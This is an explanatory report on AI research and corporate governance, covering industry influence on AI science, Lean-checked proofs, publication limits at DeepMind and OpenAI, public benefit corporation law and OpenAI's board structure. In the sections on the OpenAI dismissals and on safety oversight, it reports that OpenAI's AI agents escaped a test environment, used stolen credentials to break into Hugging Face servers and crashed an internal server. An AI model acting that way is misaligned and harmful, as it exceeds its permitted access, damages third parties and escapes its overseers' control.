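Industry's share of the most-cited papers has dropped further. Stanford HAI credits industry with 19 of the 100 most-cited AI publications of 2022 and six of the top 100 of 2024, though the 2024 figure may change as citations build up. Google appears on seven of the 2024 papers, as many as Stanford. This is more than the industry total because Stanford HAI counts papers written jointly with universities separately. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) lists Google and Microsoft as the two largest single contributors to research on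 foundation models, although 611 academic institutions together produced 4,851 papers and 163 companies produced 1,425.

### Does corporate money capture the field?

Meredith Whittaker, a former Google employee who co-founded the AI Now Institute, argued in *The Steep Cost of Capture* (2021) that the technology companies had gained power over the academics who might criticise them. She wrote that recent progress in AI depends on computing power and data that a handful of companies control, so academics who want to work at the frontier need those companies' jobs, grants or machines. In her view, this dependence affects which questions academics ask and makes criticism risky. She compared the companies' influence with that of the American military on universities during the Cold War.

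In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, also from 2021, Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla compared technology companies' funding of academics with the tobacco industry's. They argued that such funding can improve a company's public image, influence universities' decisions and scientists' research plans, and help the company find sympathetic academics it can use. None of this requires anyone to falsify a result, and peer review would not detect it because reviewers see only the papers submitted, not the projects researchers never started.

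Some later evidence fits the argument. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that corporate safety research concentrates on work done before a model's release, such as alignment and testing, and pays less attention to problems in use, such as bias. The analysis of Big Tech funding found that funded papers cite one another disproportionately. OpenAI's economists openly state the belief they start from in *The “How” and “Why”*, a post about how they choose topics. They "believe strongly that AI is transformational". They may well be right, but OpenAI's investors also have money riding on that belief.

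One reply to Whittaker is that industry research is good. *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (2026) summarises a study of hundreds of thousands of AI conference articles, which found that papers from industry teams were more likely to be disruptive and highly cited. But Whittaker's complaint was about who sets the research agenda, not the quality of the work, and if industry does dominate the field, that might itself lead researchers to cite industry papers heavily.

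Coakley and colleagues compared the openness of academic and industry papers on seven kinds of documentation, including code, data and hardware, for each conference and year. Industry papers did better in 200 comparisons and academic papers in 177, with one tie, a difference that chance could explain. Academic papers were ahead until 2017, and industry papers have been ahead since 2018. The researchers suggest that the industry papers still reaching conferences may be essentially academic work whose code no longer gives the company an advantage. If so, these papers are a poor guide to companies' unpublished research.

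Public and nonprofit bodies also remain the main funders of AI research, and companies have given academics free programming libraries that many use daily, such as PyTorch and TensorFlow. Complete capture is therefore implausible, but the dependence Whittaker described could still be strong in work that needs the largest models. Comparing the conclusions of papers with and without company funding on the same question would test the charge of bias more directly than counting papers or citations.

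Google and OpenAI are among the supporting partners of the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026*, the source of these counts, as is the US National Science Foundation. The Index discloses this support, and its findings about secrecy at both companies are unflattering. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson thought policy should aim to give academics enough capability to audit companies' models or build alternatives, regardless of how much of the research is done at universities.

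### Proofs that outsiders can check

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). It was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a small, well-tested program checks that every step follows from the ones before. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician outside Anthropic, also ran computer checks, and confirmed the result and a 76,000-line version of the proof in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

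A proof of the Riemann hypothesis checked by the software Lean would be first-rate science, and in one respect the check is stricter than peer review. A referee may miss a gap in a long argument or give a famous author the benefit of the doubt, whereas Lean checks every step in the same way, whoever wrote it. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the check again. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, but that is much less work than reading the proof. Disclosure of interests hardly matters here, because a commercial motive cannot make an invalid step pass.

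According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (December 2026), one of OpenAI's internal models disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology, in six papers dated 4 December, with the main result proved in Lean. Two days earlier, Anthropic had posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. A formal version of that proof also passed proof checkers, as Matemáticas y sus fronteras reported in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (December 2026). These programs check a proof the same way regardless of who employs its author or whether the author is a person.

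Outsiders cannot fully verify how the companies arrived at the proofs. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge, who described guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Readers have to take his word for the division of labour, and they cannot repeat a discovery made by an internal model they cannot use. The proofs earn Anthropic and OpenAI real standing in mathematics, but they are not evidence for what either company reports about jobs or the safety of its products. On those subjects, readers depend much more on the company's willingness to publish bad news.

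### Do developers publish less than they used to?

Google DeepMind has made publication harder, at least for some papers. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists, reported stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). The new rules included a six-month embargo on strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. Researchers also said, according to Sherwood News, that DeepMind had held back work that made its own models look bad and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's. One scientist doubted that DeepMind would now release something like the transformer paper.

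DeepMind replied that it still publishes hundreds of papers a year and that early decisions save researchers wasted effort, according to Joshua Berkowitz's summary of the report. Both accounts can be true, since a company can publish hundreds of papers and withhold the few that matter most to its competitors. The rules may have driven some researchers away. Fortune (2026) reports that DeepMind became less able to attract and keep researchers at about the time it tightened the rules, and the data firm Zeki thinks they made it less appealing to people who care about research. But a quarter of those who left in the previous year went to Anthropic, and the timing alone does not show that they left in order to publish.

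At OpenAI, the complaints are about which topics researchers can publish on. Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, said on leaving in October 2024 that it had become "hard" for him to publish on "all the topics" he cared about, as eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* recalls. WIRED later reported that OpenAI had become "more guarded" about negative findings from its economists, such as how many jobs AI might replace. At least two employees reportedly resigned over this, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*. One of them, Tom Cunningham, went to METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities. OpenAI's jobs report the following April did include a figure for jobs at risk, though with a reassuring interpretation.

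These accounts come largely from people unhappy enough to talk to reporters. But they agree with the public record of what companies disclose about their models. Stanford HAI found that developers' transparency about foundation models declined in 2025, after improving the year before.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Freedom to publish is of limited use to safety researchers if they cannot talk to outsiders while a problem is unfolding. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. METR, which OpenAI brought in to investigate, published a detailed report in late August. About a month later OpenAI dismissed three of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, who had been METR's technical contact; Mikita Balesni, who had also worked on the investigation;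 and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager.

OpenAI says the three broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) quotes the company calling this a "breach of trust" and saying the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct involving several violations. OpenAI gave no details and did not connect the dismissals with METR or the Hugging Face incident.

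The three give a different account. Korbak says OpenAI told him orally, not in writing, that it dismissed him for how he had communicated with METR, and he says talking to METR was his job. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny that they went beyond their jobs in dealing with outsiders or leaked a story about whether people could still monitor the reasoning of OpenAI's newest models. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable. According to the letter, senior people at OpenAI supported this work, and he removed sensitive details before sharing documents.

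In Wang's case, OpenAI had given her access to an executive's email for recruiting. According to the letter, she asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it, but the department did not. She then opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

A university, like a company, might dismiss a researcher for breaking confidentiality rules, for example by mishandling patients' records. The two differ more in procedure. A tenured professor can usually demand written charges and a hearing before colleagues. At OpenAI, the company wrote the rules, investigated the alleged breach and decided the penalty, and the letter describes the policies for the Hugging Face investigation as "being developed in real time". Outsiders cannot tell whether the three broke the rules without seeing their messages and the rules as they stood at the time.

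The letter also expresses a wider fear that colleagues will now avoid outside evaluators, or that OpenAI will use the case to restrict METR's access. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had publicly promised independent evaluators ongoing access similar to that of employees. METR and other evaluators will know whether he keeps that promise, but they can tell the public only if they remain free to speak.

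## What do the legal forms of AI developers require of them?

OpenAI could decide on the three dismissals by itself because American law leaves the running of a company to its directors and the managers they appoint. But the law does determine who chooses the directors, whose interests they must serve and who can sue them. All three depend on the company's organisational form, meaning its legal type and its rules on ownership, voting and control.

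Frontier developers use four legal forms. Meta is an ordinary corporation, Google DeepMind is a subsidiary, Anthropic is a public benefit corporation (PBC), and OpenAI combines a PBC with a nonprofit. The table gives the usual American rules. Where states differ, it follows Delaware law, because Anthropic and many other large companies are incorporated there.

| Form | Who elects the directors | Whom they must serve | Who can sue them for failing to | What the organisation must publish |
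|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corporation | Stockholders | The corporation and its stockholders | Stockholders, with no minimum holding | Little while private; full accounts once listed |
| Nonprofit | Often the sitting directors | The charitable purpose | Mainly the state attorney general | An annual tax return |
| Public benefit corporation | Stockholders | Stockholders, people the company affects, and a stated public benefit | Stockholders with a minimum holding | The same as an ordinary corporation, plus a report to stockholders every two years |
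| Wholly owned subsidiary | The parent company | The parent company | The parent company | Usually nothing separate; the parent's accounts include its results |

### Ordinary corporations, nonprofits and subsidiaries

The Delaware Code lets the founders of an ordinary corporation state its purpose as broadly as "any lawful act or activity". Its directors may care about workers or the public, but *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations* (Dammann, 2024) notes that Delaware law is widely thought to let them act on this only where it also serves stockholders' long-term wealth. This limit still leaves directors wide discretion in everyday decisions. A board that delays a dangerous product can argue that an accident would ruin the company, and judges rarely overrule informed directors who have no conflict of interest. Directors have less discretion when they sell control of the company. The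 *Revlon* doctrine, named after a 1986 Delaware case, then requires them to seek the best value reasonably available for stockholders.

A nonprofit has no stockholders, so its directors often choose their own successors, as those of OpenAI's nonprofit do. The people it exists to benefit generally cannot sue if the directors neglect them, and the state attorney general acts on their behalf. 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, an interview with Tyler Whitmer, a critic of the company's 2024 restructuring plan, recounts how attorneys general rejected the plan and obtained major concessions. But enforcement depends on a few public officials having the time and will to act. A nonprofit's public tax return shows its income and its leaders' pay, but nothing about the safety of an AI model.

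A subsidiary is a company that another company controls. If the parent owns all the stock, the subsidiary's directors must run it for the parent's benefit, whatever mission its scientists believe in. A parent can give up some of this control by contract, as Unilever did when it bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000. Unilever accepted a board of independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's "social mission" (Fried and Reiter, 2026, *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*).

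The arrangement held for about two decades. In July 2021 the Ben & Jerry's board announced, over Unilever's objections, that it would not renew the licence of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value. In 2022 Unilever went against the board's wishes and gave the Israeli company what it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently. Fried and Reiter conclude that directors who answer to nobody can harm both investors and their own cause. Fried has been an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes the paper covers.

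### Delaware's public benefit corporation law

Delaware introduced the public benefit corporation (PBC) in 2013. A PBC can pay dividends and list its shares. Its stockholders elect the directors unless the charter, its founding legal document, gives that power to a particular class of shares, as Anthropic's partly does. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* adds five main rules to those for ordinary corporations.

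The charter must name at least one specific public benefit. The law defines a public benefit as a positive effect, or a reduction of negative effects, on people, communities or interests other than stockholders as such. It may be artistic, religious, scientific or almost anything else. Anthropic names "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". The benefit evidently doesn't have to be very specific. *PBCs and the Pursuit of Corporate Good* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2022) quotes the education company Laureate's stated benefit, "to produce a positive effect for society and students" through its courses. The first half of that nearly repeats the legal definition.

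Directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) must balance its stated public benefit against the interests of stockholders and of the people the company affects. The law does not weight or rank the three. Not For Private Gain, a campaign over OpenAI's restructuring, objected to the change partly because a PBC's directors have no duty to put a charitable mission above everything else.

The third rule protects the directors' judgement. They have met their duties to stockholders if they were informed, had no personal interest in the decision, and made a choice that was "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". A plaintiff therefore has to show that the decision was close to indefensible. Owning company stock does not by itself give directors a conflict of interest, so a director with a fortune in the company's shares can still count as disinterested when weighing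 profit against the public interest. Unless the charter provides otherwise, a director without a conflict who fails to balance the two has not acted in bad faith or disloyally. Delaware does not let a charter excuse directors from paying damages for those kinds of misconduct.

At least every two years, the company must send its stockholders a statement about the public benefit and the people the company affects. The statement must set out the objectives and the standards for measuring progress, both chosen by the board, along with facts based on those standards and an assessment of how well the company did. The law does not require the company to report yearly, publish the statement or use an outside certifier, but its charter or bylaws can.

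Finally, only stockholders can sue to enforce the balance, and only if they hold enough shares. In an unlisted company, the plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the shares. In a listed company, they must together own at least 2% or $2 million worth, whichever is less, so the $2 million threshold applies to any listed company worth more than $100 million.

At Anthropic's offering price of $83, the $2 million holding needed to sue is about 24,100 shares, or roughly one in every 47,000 of the 1.127 billion shares offered (Anthropic, 2026). According to *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026), that price valued the company at $1.5 trillion, so a flat 2% rule would have required a holding of about $30 billion. Plaintiffs can pool their shares, so a hundred people with 241 each would have enough. The law uses the market value on the day they sue, so if the share price halved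 they would need about 48,200 shares.

Listing on the stock exchange therefore made such a suit far easier to bring. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, when it was still private, so a 2% stake was worth about $19 billion. Now that the company is listed, a modest pension fund could meet the threshold.

Members of the public have no claim under this law, because it states that a person's interest in the public benefit does not give directors a duty to that person. Someone harmed by an AI model might sue the company on other grounds, such as negligence, but not for failing to benefit humanity.

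### The sale of Twitter

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, uses Elon Musk's 2022 purchase of Twitter to show when a company's legal form could matter. In Ortutay (2026), *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, he supposes that Twitter's directors thought Musk "the wrong guy to police the public square". Musk's offer was so far above their advisers' valuation of the company that, in Gadinis's view, rejecting it would have breached their duties. Directors of a PBC could have weighed the likely effect on public debate against the price, and might have refused.

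Bebchuk, Kastiel and Toniolo (2023), in *How Twitter Pushed Stakeholders under the Bus*, treat the directors' behaviour as more of a choice. They conclude that Twitter's leaders disregarded the company's employees and professed values, and looked after only stockholders and themselves. If so, a different legal form would have removed an excuse but might not have changed the outcome, since a PBC's board may also accept the highest bid.

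A Delaware court first ruled on the question on 29 July 2026, in *Drakes Landing Associates v. Tilden Park Capital Management*. The case concerned MPower Financing, a PBC that finances student loans and was running short of cash. A committee of its directors approved a rescue by two existing investors, who could raise their stake from about 25% to nearly 85% by converting their loans into shares. Other stockholders sued, arguing that the committee should have searched harder for a better deal.

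The court dismissed the case. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, 2026) explains that directors of a PBC who sell control have no duty simply to get the best value for stockholders, because that would contradict their duty to balance. Their law firm, Wilson Sonsini, appears on the cover of Anthropic's stock market filing. Sidley's *Court of Chancery Confirms No Price-Maximization Duty on Public Benefit Corporation Directors* (2026) adds that the stockholders lost because they challenged only the price. They needed to allege facts showing that the directors had not informed themselves about all three interests they must balance. The court left open whether judges should review the sale of a PBC more strictly than its everyday decisions.

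The ruling supports Gadinis on the law. But MPower's directors were defending a financing deal against investors who thought the price was too low, not turning down money to protect students. The court also rejected as unsupported a late claim that the directors had done no balancing at all. The case therefore reveals little about how they weighed the public benefit.

### A vague duty, or useful cover?

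Critics think the duty to balance is too vague to restrain a company that wants to ignore it. *The Future or Fancy?* (Dorff, Hicks and Davidoff Solomon, 2021) reports that some critics say the form lets businesses "green wash" the ordinary pursuit of profit. *The "Value" of a Public Benefit Corporation* (Fisch and Davidoff Solomon, 2021) found that the form requires a stated purpose but otherwise leaves stockholders with much the same control as they have over an ordinary corporation. Most of the purpose statements it examined were too vague and aspirational to have legal significance.

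Enforcement is also rare. The first decision on directors' duties came thirteen years after the law, and the plaintiffs in that case wanted a better price. This is unsurprising, because the law gives stockholders the right to sue, and they usually gain when directors favour profit.

AI makes the vagueness worse because its developers hope to cure diseases and create general prosperity, so they can present almost any product as a benefit to humanity, and may sincerely believe it. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that people in the Silicon Valley "bubble" might not ask the right questions about how to measure public benefit.

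Defenders of the form reply that it gives directors legal protection when they refuse profit. Suppose a board wants to withhold a model it considers unsafe, although a competitor is about to release a similar one and take its customers. Directors of an ordinary corporation would have to argue that holding back serves stockholders in the long run. They could often do so plausibly, so the two forms differ less than they first appear to. Directors of a PBC could admit that stockholders will lose money even in the long run and still defend the decision. *A Strong First Step* (2026) also defends the form, arguing that regular reporting makes directors reflect on past decisions and that the commitment helps shape a company's culture.

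The legal protection is real, as MPower's directors found, but it helps the public only if directors want to use it and keep their seats afterwards. The law permits a board to put safety before profit but does very little to make it do so, so who elects the board matters more than how the duty is worded.

### Earlier listed benefit corporations

Before 2020, Laureate was the only PBC with publicly traded shares, according to ImpactAlpha's *A stock market test for stakeholder capitalism*. About a dozen more joined it over the next year and a half, including the insurer Lemonade and the online course provider Coursera. The eyewear company Warby Parker became a PBC as it went public in 2021. Veeva Systems, a software company listed since 2013, converted from an ordinary corporation to a PBC in 2021.

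Veeva's stockholders backed the change by more than 99%, National Law Review's *Public Benefit Corporations are Going Public* reports. In July 2020, Delaware had reduced the vote required for conversion from a supermajority to a simple majority. Under current law, the board and a majority of the voting stock can also remove the public benefit, and so leave the form, unless the charter requires a larger vote.

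Investors may have accepted the form so readily because they expected it to cost them nothing. In disclosures quoted by Mintz (2021), Lemonade and the biotechnology company Zymergen said they did not believe that investing in a PBC "differs materially" from investing in any other corporation.

Companies can bind themselves more tightly than the law requires, and some have. Dammann compared the charters of all 19 PBCs that had been publicly traded by early 2024, excluding shell companies set up to buy other businesses, with those of similar ordinary corporations. A few PBC charters contained several provisions reinforcing the public commitment, others had none, and most fell in between. Companies whose law firms had more relevant experience were more likely to include such provisions. Dammann took this as a sign that the form was still developing and advised regulators against tightening the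 rules too soon.

Veeva and Warby Parker are an imperfect guide to the AI companies. They are far smaller, and a company that sells glasses or business software will seldom have to choose between its public benefit and its main product. Anthropic might one day have to delay or withdraw Claude to serve its stated benefit. Fried and Reiter think this sharp conflict sets OpenAI and Anthropic apart, and both companies have added their own controls to the basic legal form.

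Even the basic form gives the words "public benefit corporation" a little legal content, whereas "lab" has none. Google's motto "Don't Be Evil", which it included in its 2004 prospectus, was not legally binding either. Meta could rename Meta Superintelligence Labs without changing any legal duties. If Anthropic gave up its status as a PBC, its directors would no longer have to balance profit against the public benefit or report on it, and no stockholder could sue them for failing to.

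## Who controls OpenAI?

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, is a public benefit corporation, but a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation appoints all its directors. The Foundation's control comes from a special class of shares, as it held only about a quarter of the company's stock when this structure took effect in October 2025. Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board, so largely the same people run the business and the charity that oversees it. OpenAI adopted this arrangement after ten years and several changes of plan.

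### From donors to investors, 2015 to 2019

When OpenAI began in 2015, its backers pledged $1 billion, and Elon Musk and Sam Altman became co-chairs of the board. The donors had no votes, so the directors held the power. Musk lost his formal say when he left the board in 2018, although he had contributed $38 million, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

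OpenAI later said it had received about $130 million in donations, far less than donors had pledged and too little for the computing power it wanted. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary that could take outside investment. The nonprofit controlled the subsidiary through a general partner, the entity that manages a limited partnership, and investors could not vote on who sat on the nonprofit's board. Only a minority of the directors could hold stakes in the subsidiary, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

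OpenAI called this a "capped-profit" company because it limited what investors could earn. In the first round, the limit was 100 times the investment, so an investor who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and any excess would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI expected to set lower limits for later investors. The cap mattered only if OpenAI became enormously profitable, which its leaders thought possible if it built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

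### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four of its six members voted to dismiss him: Ilya Sutskever, the technology executive Adam D'Angelo, the policy researcher Helen Toner and the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley. The board also removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as its chair, and he resigned.

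Microsoft had promised OpenAI about $13 billion by then, but it had no seat on the board and no legal power to reverse the decision. It offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to accept the offer unless the directors resigned. Altman had his job back within five days. Of the four directors who had voted against him, only D'Angelo kept his seat. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became chair, and Altman rejoined the board in March 2024.

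The directors had the right to dismiss Altman, and nobody had to change a rule to bring him back. They gave way because a board cannot run a company whose staff have left, and Microsoft's offer to hire the employees made their threat to leave believable. Many employees also had money at stake, since OpenAI was arranging a sale of staff shares that valued it at about $86 billion. That doesn't prove money was their motive, and they may have thought Altman served the mission better than the board did. In either case, the nonprofit's legal control was not enough to overcome opposition from the employees and the investor it depended on.

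### The plan to end nonprofit control

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. OpenAI said this would let it raise money on "conventional terms" (quoted in KQED's *Calls Grow for OpenAI to Make Good on Its Promises*). The nonprofit would have kept a stake and run charitable programmes. But according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the nonprofit would no longer have overseen the business.

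Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, had begun a review that October in response to news that OpenAI planned such a change. Because OpenAI is a Delaware nonprofit, she represents its beneficiaries, who are "all of humanity". California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises charities that hold assets in his state. On 9 April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned him to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. The signatories included the California Endowment, the Omidyar Network and a Teamsters council, according to the San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets*.

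In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI complained of "serious misconceptions" in the petition. But by the time it sent that letter in May, it had dropped the most disputed part of the plan and agreed that the nonprofit would stay in control. Jennings attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" from her and Bonta. Taylor (2025) also acknowledges in *Built to benefit everyone* that OpenAI made several changes as a result of talks with the two offices.

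### The structure since October 2025

OpenAI completed the change, which it calls a recapitalisation, on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became OpenAI Group PBC. Both have the same mission, to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held 26% of the business on that date, worth about $130 billion, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The Foundation also received a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

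The profit caps disappeared, so the investor in the earlier example whose $10 million grew to $1.5 billion would now keep all of it. In return, the Foundation shares in every rise in the company's value from the start. It gained wealth it can spend sooner but gave up most of its claim on the extreme profits the caps had reserved for it.

Critics disagree with OpenAI about whether this was a fair trade. Zvi Mowshowitz argued that a deal at fair market value would have left the nonprofit with more than half the shares, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. He reasoned that the company could be worth trillions if AGI succeeded, so the nonprofit should not sell its claim cheaply. OpenAI says the board took independent financial advice and approved the terms unanimously. Jennings also hired her own financial adviser, Moelis, and did not object. The right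 price depends largely on how likely enormous profits are, which neither side can demonstrate.

### How a minority owner appoints the board

The OpenAI Foundation appoints all of OpenAI's directors, though its stake in the profits is only 26%. It holds all the Class N common stock, the only stock that carries the right to appoint directors. It would keep this power even if its stake fell to 5%. If each share carried one vote instead, Microsoft and the other holders could outvote the Foundation by 74 to 26.

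The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI protects this right. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell the business or issue more Class N stock. It also needs approval to create most other kinds of stock that can vote on directors.

The memorandum gives the Foundation the "sole" power to appoint directors but does not use that word for its power to remove them. Not For Private Gain, the campaign that opposed the restructuring, interprets this to mean that others share the power to remove directors. If so, other stockholders might be able to vote a director out, but the Foundation would still choose the replacement.

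The Foundation's board can also give up its Class N stock. It must tell California's attorney general at least 21 days before it agrees to a change of control or to a charter amendment that removes its right to appoint directors. The attorney general can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to examine the proposal. But the memorandum doesn't give the attorney general a veto, so blocking the change would require other powers over charities.

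### Who decides on safety

OpenAI's directors usually must balance different interests, but under the company's charter they may consider only the mission on "safety and security issues". The version Jennings announced explicitly rules out considering stockholders' financial interests on these issues. Not For Private Gain calls this the most important concession the attorneys general obtained.

OpenAI has not publicly explained what it counts as a safety or security issue under the exception, as Not For Private Gain (2026) points out. A decision to release a model that could help hackers presumably qualifies, but it is unclear whether a contract with the Pentagon would.

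The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees how the company develops and releases models. It can demand extra safeguards or halt a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the company, but he can attend its board meetings as an observer and receives the same information as the directors.

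The committee has used these powers. Kolter testified in May 2026 that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for more information had held up others. He said nobody had pushed back. OpenAI has not said which models were delayed or why.

The break-in at Hugging Face that July raised harder questions, because the models responsible were still in testing. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to the tests on 27 June but advised that stopping the tests "was not required". Agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and the company resumed testing three days later. The public does not know whether anyone told the committee. OpenAI says the committee is overseeing the investigation, but its members are part-time directors. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee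 the company.

On 16 November 2026 Bonta sued over the incident. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names both the company and the Foundation as defendants. The state alleges unfair business practices and a public nuisance, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

### Two boards with mostly the same members

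The memorandum gave the OpenAI Foundation a year to have at least one director besides Kolter who served only on the Foundation's board. In July 2026 the Foundation appointed two bank executives, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, but put both on the company's board as well. Not For Private Gain noted that their banks are large enough customers for OpenAI to feature them on its website.

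Paul Christiano's appointment on 9 September met the condition about six weeks before the deadline. Christiano led OpenAI's work on alignment, the problem of making AI act as people intend, from 2017 to 2021, and later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. He joined the safety committee and became a non-voting observer on the company's board. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The OpenAI Foundation says that in that role he will stay out of OpenAI matters and all model evaluations.

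The Foundation now has eleven directors, and all but Kolter and Christiano also serve on the company's board. If the Foundation decides by simple majority, as most boards do, removing one of the company's directors takes six votes. Even if Kolter and Christiano both voted for removal, at least four votes would have to come from that director's colleagues on the company's board.

The *OpenAI Report Card*, a website that graded the company on the first anniversary of the agreement, bases its main criticism on this overlap. The site is probably the work of EyesOnOpenAI, which the Economic Security Project describes as a coalition of more than 60 California civic groups. The site mentions a letter its writers sent to Bonta in May 2026, and Russell's *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties* reports that EyesOnOpenAI wrote to him about a contract with the chip maker Cerebras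 that the site also criticises. This evidence is circumstantial, but the coalition has campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring since 2025, so the site's judgements need checking against other sources.

The *OpenAI Report Card* concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent". Its count of two independent directors out of eleven matches the Foundation's announcements. It also reports that Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo personally held shares in Cerebras, a supplier with which OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract. For Altman and D'Angelo, this adds a personal interest to the two duties they already have as members of both boards. Holding shares in a supplier is not evidence of wrongdoing, since directors can declare an interest and abstain.

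The site also claims that OpenAI dropped explicit references to safety from the nonprofit's mission during the restructuring, but this criticism is less well supported. Not For Private Gain, which is also critical of OpenAI, found no public change to the mission since the restructuring. The two statements may refer to different periods or documents, and the memorandum requires the mission in the nonprofit's founding certificate to stay the same.

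OpenAI has not answered the site directly, but it gave its reasons for the overlap when it introduced the structure. It wanted the mission and commercial success to "advance together" and to avoid "fragmented governance". This reasoning has some merit. Toner later said that the 2023 board learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and directors who attend the company's meetings should be better informed. But Kolter and Christiano get that information as observers, without taking on a duty to the company's stockholders. More observer seats would keep the Foundation's directors informed and leave them freer to disagree with the company.

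Steven Adler, who once led a product safety team at OpenAI, made a similar point when the attorneys general approved the structure. He told CalMatters, in an article that LAist carried, that he hoped for "a truly independent body" with no profit incentive.

Conflicts can also arise on issues other than safety, where the company's directors must consider stockholders' interests. OpenAI has proposed that several AI companies each give the US government a 5% stake. If OpenAI issued new shares for this, every current owner's stake would shrink. If the Foundation gave up some of its own shares instead, only its stake would shrink. Nine people would have to consider that choice on behalf of both the Foundation and the other investors.

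Even so, OpenAI has kept many of its promises. The Not For Private Gain campaign reviewed 20 commitments in September 2026, shortly before Christiano joined, and judged OpenAI compliant or presumably compliant on 13. It found OpenAI potentially noncompliant on three: putting only the mission first in safety decisions, giving the Foundation enough resources, and having a majority of independent directors. Altman was the only director who worked for the company, but the campaign thought most of the others had business ties that might affect their judgement.

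### The Foundation's wealth

The Foundation is now the largest charity in the United States by assets, ahead of Harvard University and the Gates Foundation. At the end of 2025 it held $140.2 billion in OpenAI stock and $26.8 billion in rights to stock, about $167 billion in total, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

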